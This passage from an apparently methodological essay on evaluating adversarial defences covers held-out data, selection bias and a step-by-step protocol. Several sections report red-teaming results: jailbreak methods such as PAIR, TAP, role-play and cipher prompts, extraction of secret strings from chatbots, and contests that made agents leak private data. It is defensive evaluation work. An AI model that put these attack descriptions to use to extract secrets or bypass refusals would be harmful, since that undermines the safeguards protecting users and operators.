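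GCG attacks succeeded about 6% of the time on the hardened model, compared with about 30% on Llama 2, the next most robust model family. But two other methods, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on roughly half of the behaviours. Both use a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language until the target complies.

The test behaviours were equally new in all three cases, so the difference came from the attack. R2D2 resisted GCG on requests that were not in its training data, but much of that resistance did not carry over to fluent rewordings. A developer who split the behaviours correctly but tested only with GCG would have reported an attack success rate several times too low.

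### A defence chosen on one language model

A developer may also choose a defence on one model and deploy it on another. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open-weight language models with 250 prompts each, then tried four defences on two of them. Each test of a defence used the same 20 prompts. Ten disguised the request, for example with ciphers or altered spelling, and ten told the model to play an unrestricted character. The attack success rates were:

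| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 50% |
| Block prompts that match a list of suspicious patterns | 25% | 35% |
| Remind the model to refuse harmful requests | 5% | 10% |
| Paraphrase the prompt first | 5% | 60% |
| Block prompts with unusual characters or encodings | 45% | 50% |

Paraphrasing and the reminder look equally good when tested only on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who chose paraphrasing on that evidence and used it on Mistral-7B would have had no protection.

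Paraphrasing reduced the number of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from nine to one, while on Mistral-7B the number rose from ten to twelve. Niloy and Rahaman rightly treat the rise as too small to mean much. The difference between the two models' results with paraphrasing is less likely to be due to chance, since the Wilson intervals are 1% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39% to 78% for Mistral-7B. But the defence also differed between the models, because each paraphrased its own prompts. Mistral-7B may have been worse at paraphrasing or more likely to comply with a paraphrased request, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

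The judge is a more serious problem. It counted any answer of 50 characters or more as a successful attack unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The list used straight apostrophes, so the judge missed refusals such as "I can't" when the model used a curly apostrophe. In the main experiment, it counted at least 49 refusals by Llama-3.1-8B as successes, out of 102. This could also have inflated that model's 45% attack success rate without a defence, and paraphrasing might then have lowered the rate partly by changing how the model worded its refusals. Niloy and Rahaman scored the defences only with this judge and call the results provisional.

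They used a language model as a second judge for the main experiment. They also decided to count partly harmful answers as successes after seeing the judge's labels. Under that rule, attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time across all seven models, compared with 2.6% when only fully harmful answers count. Choosing the measure after seeing the data can change a result far more than choosing a checkpoint does.

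The attacks were not held out either. The blocked patterns target role-play and encoded text, and the reminder is an instruction to refuse regardless of persona or encoding, so both defences cover the two kinds of attack in the test. The low attack success rates with the reminder show that it can work on two models against the kinds of attack it mentions, but they are poor evidence of how well it works against other kinds.

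### An image competition with hidden images

In a competition, the organisers can hide both the inputs and the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Google researchers ran for the NeurIPS conference in 2017. Some teams wrote programs that attacked ImageNet classifiers, and others wrote defended classifiers.

Teams developed their programs on 1,000 public images and could enter practice rounds. For the final, each team submitted a fixed program by a deadline. The organisers then ran every attack on 5,000 images that no team had seen, with perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and ran every defence on the attacked images. Each defence's score was the share of these images that it classified correctly.

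Defenders could not have chosen a checkpoint using the final images or tuned a filter to the final attacks. The winning defence, from a team at Tsinghua University, classified about 95% of the attacked images correctly. It used a denoiser, a network trained to remove perturbations from images before they are classified. The runner-up scored about 92% by randomly resizing each image and placing it at a random position in a larger frame.

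Those scores were averages over attack programs that had no access to the defences they faced. Kurakin and colleagues also reported each defence's score against its most successful attacker, and these scores were far lower. The ranking therefore depended partly on which attacks other teams submitted.

Once the winning denoiser was public, Athalye and Carlini attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked and reduced its accuracy to 0%, as reported in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had also reduced the accuracy of the runner-up's random resizing to 0%, although the competition entry combined the resizing with an adversarially trained network. The hidden images had prevented entrants from selecting defences on the test data, but the defences were hidden too, so the attackers could not design attacks specifically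 for them.

Comparing each team's practice score with its final score would not isolate selection bias, because the images, the opposing attacks and often the defence changed between rounds. Ordinary machine-learning competitions allow a more controlled comparison, since the same submission receives a public score during the contest and a final score on hidden data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these two scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Those contests involved no adversarial attacks, so the result is evidence about selection bias but not about attack error.

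### Language-model competitions in which attackers moved second

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the outcome of a competition at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, in which attackers went last. The flag was a secret string placed in the instructions of a language model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Defenders could add their own instructions and filter the model's answers with ordinary code or a second language model. The defended chatbot had to remain useful, which ruled out defences that simply refused to answer.

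The defenders submitted first. Other teams then attacked the frozen defences through conversation, adjusting each message to the previous reply. The attackers had time to explore before the scored attempts began. They broke every defence at least once. The organisers published more than 137,000 of the conversations.

The defences had no comparable development score, because no opposing team was attacking while the defenders worked. Defenders could privately test only against attacks they had thought of. The important change from the 2017 competition was that attackers could respond to the defence in front of them, although they still had to work out its instructions from its replies. Some defenders exploited this by planting a false secret, which can waste an attacker's guesses but would offer little protection once the attacker knew about it.

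*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest held in 2025 to test AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and databases. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make them break their rules, for example by revealing private data. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

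That is a success rate of about 3%, but a persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 29% in 10 attempts and 97% in 100. Real attempts are not independent, but Zou and colleagues found something similar when they collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark. Nearly all of the 19 models they tested on it broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more robust.

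The benchmark is a harder test than most fixed lists because people adapted its prompts to working agents. A model released later, however, would face reused attacks. A low success rate would show that the model resists those earlier prompts, but its developers might have trained on similar ones, and measuring its robustness would require another contest.

### How hidden tests wear out, and what to hide

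A hidden test stays hidden only while its organisers reveal little about the results. Each published score gives developers some information about the data, so methods such as the Ladder restrict what a leaderboard reports. A competition with one final evaluation reveals nothing until the defences are fixed, but its results go out of date. Croce and colleagues note that the NeurIPS contests of 2017 and 2018 could rank only the defences that existed at the deadline. They keep RobustBench open to new entries instead, but they score all of them on the same public images.

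Old benchmarks can also stop separating the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, cites an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which the leading models' scores had become very close on 29. This had happened to 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so replacing a benchmark helps only for a while. When scores are this close, a small selection bias can decide which model comes first. Some newer benchmarks draw their questions from recent material, which limits how much of the test a model could have seen in training.

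Organisers can hide the test data without hiding the defence. In the 2017 competition, they hid both from the attackers, so a defence could score well because attackers didn't know how it worked. The organisers could have published each defence's code and weights after the deadline, given attackers time to study them, and then run the new attacks on the secret images. Defenders still could not have selected their defences on the test data, and the denoiser would probably have scored below 95%.

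## Published practice, and a protocol that separates selection from reporting

Most developers score their own defences, so no organiser withholds the test data from them. Reviews of published security research suggest that many researchers let test data influence their models, and that many others don't describe their tuning well enough for readers to tell whether they did.

### What reviews of security papers found

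Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over ten years. The papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions. They are not about adversarial defences, but their authors had the same opportunities to tune on test data. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt.

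Two of the pitfalls concern the test set:

- Data snooping means training a model with information that would not be available in practice. For example, a researcher might run preliminary experiments on the test data, ignore the order in which samples appeared, or remove outliers using statistics from the whole dataset.
- Biased parameter selection means that the final settings depend indirectly on the test set, for example because the researcher calibrated an alarm threshold on it.

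Data snooping affected 17 of the 30 papers (57%) throughout and another 5 in part. Biased parameter selection affected only 3 papers (10%) throughout and apparently 2 in part. But the reviewers apparently could not judge 16 others, usually because the authors had not described their settings or how they tuned them. The share affected at least in part could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 70%. Among the 14 papers the reviewers could judge, it was 36%.

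Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. Of these, 62% said that biased parameter selection is easy to avoid. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a shorter version of the study, reports the same counts, so it is not independent confirmation.

In a similar review for language models, Evertz and colleagues covered 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, about half of them on the security of the models themselves. The pitfall closest to data snooping is data leakage, which includes test data getting into the training data. It was present in 15 papers (21%), partly present in 5 and likely in 27, for a total of 47 (65%, though a later passage in the review gives 57%). "Likely" covers cases where, for example, the test data were online before the model's training cut-off, so they could have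 been in its training data, but nobody outside the company that trained it can check. Only 10 of the 47 papers discuss the problem.

These percentages do not show whether practice has improved since the papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, because their review had no "likely" category and covered different tasks.

The language-model review lists nine pitfalls, and choosing a model or defence on test data is not among them. Correcting one of the nine, prompt sensitivity, can lead to this mistake. The review found prompt sensitivity in 23 papers, which used the same prompt for every model or a prompt poorly suited to the task. Adapting the prompt to each model would address this, but a researcher who does so using the test requests is tuning on test data.

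### What the checklists ask for

Carlini and colleagues' checklist is mostly about attack error. It asks researchers to state a precise threat model, give the attacker access to the whole defence, report clean accuracy, and release the code and weights. It also includes tests of the attack itself, such as checking that doubling the number of steps does not produce more successes. Carlini and colleagues warn that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

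The checklist has no item on splitting the data or choosing the defence. It covers reporting the attack's settings and how researchers determined them, but not how they chose the defence's settings. The most closely related advice is a warning not to train on the rotations and image corruptions that researchers will later use to test general robustness.

NIST's guidance has a similar gap. In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to document the test sets, metrics and tools they use. A developer could document all of these and still have used the test set to choose the defence.

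### The protocol

Suppose a developer has a CIFAR-10 classifier, already hardened by adversarial training, and wants a more robust replacement. There are eight defences to try, with five settings each, which makes 40 candidates. The following procedure keeps the choice among them separate from the final score:

1. **Fix the threat model.** The attacker has white-box access, may cause any wrong label, and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The developer also sets a minimum clean accuracy of 80%.
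2. **Split the data before any attack.** Of the 50,000 training images, 48,000 stay in the training set and 2,000 become the validation set. The developer draws 1,000 of the 10,000 test images at random for the final evaluation and leaves the other 9,000 unused.
3. **Train and tune.** The developer trains the candidates on the 48,000 images and uses 1,000 attacked validation images to choose each candidate's checkpoint. The same stopping rule applies to the existing model, which the developer retrains as a baseline.
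4. **Screen all the candidates with a cheap attack.** Ten-step PGD, recrafted for each candidate, runs on the other 1,000 validation images.
5. **Re-rank the leaders with stronger attacks.** These include adaptive attacks, and they run on the same 1,000 validation images as the screening.
6. **Freeze the winner.** Nothing about the defence may change after this point.
7. **Attack it afresh on the 1,000 test images.** The developer recrafts the strong attacks against both the winner and the baseline, and adds an attack method that played no part in the earlier steps.
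8. **Report once.** The report gives the result whether or not it is favourable.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know about the defence, but the ReACT-CLIP evaluation assumes such an attacker. They do allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

Near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same object from almost the same angle, belong in the same set, as do all attacked versions of one image. The developer should compute any normalisation factors from the training images alone. Arp and colleagues found that researchers often compute such quantities on the entire dataset before splitting it. The developer must also set any rule for excluding images before the first attack, because otherwise they could drop the images on which a favoured defence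 fails.

Choosing each candidate defence's checkpoint on one set of validation images and comparing the candidates on another keeps the comparison fair, because a defence with 200 saved checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score than one with 20.

### Screening without losing the best candidate

Suppose the 40 candidates give these results on the validation images:

| Candidate | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy after the strong attacks |
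|---|---|---|
| JPEG filter on an unhardened network, five settings | 78–84% | 0–1% |
| Adversarial training, setting 2 | 56.0% | 51.5% |
| TRADES, setting 4 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Adversarial training, setting 3 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| TRADES, setting 3 | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial training, setting 5 | 52.0% | Not run |
| The other 30 | Below 52.0% | Not run |

A developer who kept the five best candidates from the cheap attack would have five JPEG filters, which mask gradients, and no robust model.

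A safer rule uses the fact that every attack gives an upper bound. Let $A_c$ be a candidate's accuracy under the cheap attack. Let $A_s$ be its accuracy after the strong attacks, counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeded, including the cheap one. Then $A_s(g)\le A_c(g)$ for every candidate $g$, and

$$A_c(g)<A_s(f)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_s(g)<A_s(f)$$

A candidate whose quick-attack score is below another's strong-attack score therefore cannot win. The developer runs the strong attacks on candidates in order, starting with the highest quick-attack score, and stops when the next quick-attack score is below the best strong-attack score so far. In the example, the developer stops at a quick-attack score of 52.0%, because TRADES with setting 4 kept 52.5% under the strong attacks. The developer has then run the strong attacks on nine candidates and found the same winner as if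 they had run them on all 40. This rule saves less work when many defences mask gradients, because more of them get high quick-attack scores.

The developer needs to put equal effort into attacking each finalist. If they spend a week designing an attack on one defence and an afternoon on another, the second may win only because the attack on it was weaker. One partial remedy is to run every new attack on all the finalists, adapting it to each.

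The winner's score of 52.5% is not suitable for publication. If all 40 candidates were equally good and their scores independent, the best score on 1,000 images would be 3.4 points too high on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the JPEG filters had little chance of winning and the remaining candidates are similar to one another.

### What to freeze and what to report

The frozen defence includes the weights, the preprocessing, every threshold and the software that runs them. For language models, it also includes the exact model version. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers they reviewed did not identify the model precisely enough for others to reproduce the work.

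They also measured how much attack success varied between versions of a model. They gave each model a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract the key, using 16 types of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. For CodeLlama-7B, stored with eight-bit numbers to save memory, the rate was 14% in one distributor's package and 63% in another's, so a developer who tests one package cannot assume the result holds for the other.

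The report should give clean and robust accuracy for both models, the threat model and the attack settings. It should also state that there were 40 candidates, which data the developer used to choose among them, and how many times anyone scored a model on the test images. Releasing the code and weights makes a re-attack much easier. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they tested in 2018 as evaluating them.

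### A paired interval for the gain

Suppose the final attack gives these results on the 1,000 test images:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 440 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 470 |

The old model has a robust accuracy of 47.0% and the new one 50.0%, a gain of 3.0 points. The 910 images on which both were right or both were wrong contribute nothing to the gain. If $b$ images are right only with the new model and $c$ only with the old one, the estimated gain and its standard error are

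$$\hat d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here $b=60$, $c=30$ and $n=1{,}000$, which gives a standard error of 0.94 points. The 95% interval is $3.0\pm1.96\times0.94$, or 1.15 to 4.85 points.

Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of images would give an interval of −1.4 to 7.4 points, and the developer could not rule out that the new model is worse. The paired interval is narrower because both models were tested on the same images, so the images' shared difficulty cancels when the scores are compared. Running the final attack on all 10,000 test images would narrow the paired interval to between 2.4 and 3.6 points if the proportions stayed the same, but would leave none in reserve.

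The interval does not account for attack error. If the attack missed 20 more vulnerable images on the new model than on the old one, 2 of the 3 points would come from those misses. The interval also applies only to these two trained models. To claim that one training method beats another, the developer would need to train several models with each.

The new model scored 52.5% on the validation images and 50.0% on the test images. A drop of this size is unsurprising because the model was the best of 40 candidates, and the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of 1,000 images is about 2.2 points. The drop is not a reason to choose another candidate.

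### When the final attack breaks the defence

Suppose instead that the attack in step 7 reduces the new model's accuracy to 10%. The developer can report this result, because the model was fixed before the test. But if the developer studies the failures and repairs the defence, those 1,000 images become validation data. The protocol leaves 9,000 other images unused so that the developer can test the repaired model on them. The developer also needs a new adaptive attack, since the repair may stop only the attack that prompted it.

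A developer who discovers that the attack used the wrong budget or too few steps can correct it and run it again on the same images, because the defence has not changed. But the result will be biased upwards if they look for mistakes only after a disappointing score, and so fix only the ones that made the attack too strong. The report should therefore list every correction and the score before and after it.

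Developers who retrain a model each time it fails a required test score can end up using the test images for validation without intending to. In the workflow that Ghamizi and colleagues recommend, developers repeatedly test and retrain a model, then deploy it once it meets the requirements on an independent test set. The independent set is a safeguard the first time it is used, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose the requirement is 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 images and each retrained model has a true robust accuracy of 48%. Each model has about a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck. If the developer retrains after every failure and the models' scores are independent, the chance that at least one of ten models passes is about two in three.

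### Small datasets

With only 600 labelled X-rays, setting aside separate validation and test sets would leave too few images for training. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by dividing them into equal parts, called folds, and holding out each in turn. But a developer who picks the candidate with the best cross-validated score out of 40, and then reports that score, has selected on the data used for reporting. Arp and colleagues list this as a form of test snooping. With 600 images and 40 equally good, independent candidates, the reported score would be 4.4 points too high on average.

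Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting the whole selection process inside another round of cross-validation:

1. Divide the 600 images into five outer folds of 120, keeping all the images of one patient together.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 480 images into four inner folds, and use cross-validation on them to choose among the 40 candidates under attack.
3. Retrain the winner on all 480 images, freeze it, and attack it on the 120 images set aside.
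4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds, and combine the results for all 600 images.

Each image then counts once towards the score, in a test of a model trained and selected without that image. The five rounds may select different models, so the score describes the selection procedure rather than any single model. To get a model for deployment, the developer runs the selection again on all 600 images.

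Each outer round takes $40\times4+1=161$ training runs, or 805 in total. Reducing the list to eight candidates in advance lowers the total to 165. The usual interval for 600 images is only approximate, because the five models share most of their training data.

The selection has to follow a fixed procedure. If the developer looks at the outer scores, adds a promising defence to the list and starts again, they have used the outer folds for selection.

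### Test sets that have already been used

Many developers will read about this protocol after they have tested dozens of models on their only test set. They can still disclose how many times they saw a test score that could have influenced a later choice. For 40 such looks at 10,000 images, the general bound on the average bias is 1.4 points if the developer fixed all the candidates beforehand, and 13 points if each score could influence the next candidate. These are upper limits, not estimates of the actual bias, but they help a reader judge whether a claimed gain of half a point deserves confidence.

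The remedy is to evaluate the defence on fresh data. A new sample of 1,000 images can be enough to detect a three-point gain, as in the paired example. Because the new images may be harder or easier than the old ones, the developer should attack both models on them instead of relying on the old model's published score.

For language models, a defence's developer often cannot count how many times the test requests have been used, because the company that trained the model may have used them without saying so. Requests written after the model's training cut-off avoid this problem, as long as the developer also keeps them out of the defence's training and tuning.

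### Computing time and lost training data

The extra attacks often take much less computing time than training. Both can be measured in passes, where one pass computes the gradient for one image once. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs about 11 passes per image. On 48,000 images for 100 epochs, that is 53 million passes for one candidate, or 2.1 billion for 40 candidates. A strong attack of 1,000 steps on 1,000 images needs at most one million passes per candidate. Attacking nine finalists this way adds less than 0.5% to the computation used for training, and attacking all 40 candidates would add about 2%.

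The objection is stronger for defences that need no training, such as image filters, because the attacks then take up almost all the computation. It is also stronger for language models, where each attempt may involve generating and judging a long answer. Screening helps in both cases. The developer can also use fewer images and accept a wider interval. This is better than using a weaker attack, because the interval shows the loss of precision, while the score would not show the error from a weak attack.

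Adaptive attacks also take expert time, which is harder to reduce. A small team may not be able to design a new attack for every finalist. It could consider only two or three defences it knows how to attack, or pay an outside group to attack the winning defence after freezing it. If the outside group breaks it, the team can publish that result but will need unused test images to evaluate the next version.

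Setting aside validation images also leaves fewer for training, although in the example the reduction is only 2,000 of 50,000. Rice and colleagues needed only 1,000 validation images to choose a checkpoint almost as good as the best one on the test set. If data are scarcer, the developer can choose the settings and the number of epochs on validation images, then retrain on the training and validation images together before freezing the model, as Goodfellow and colleagues did on MNIST. The test score remains valid because the test images played no part in the choice. But no validation images are left to show whether the retraining went wrong, and robust overfitting may begin at a slightly different epoch. When the validation set takes only 4% of the training images, the developer can reasonably skip the retraining.
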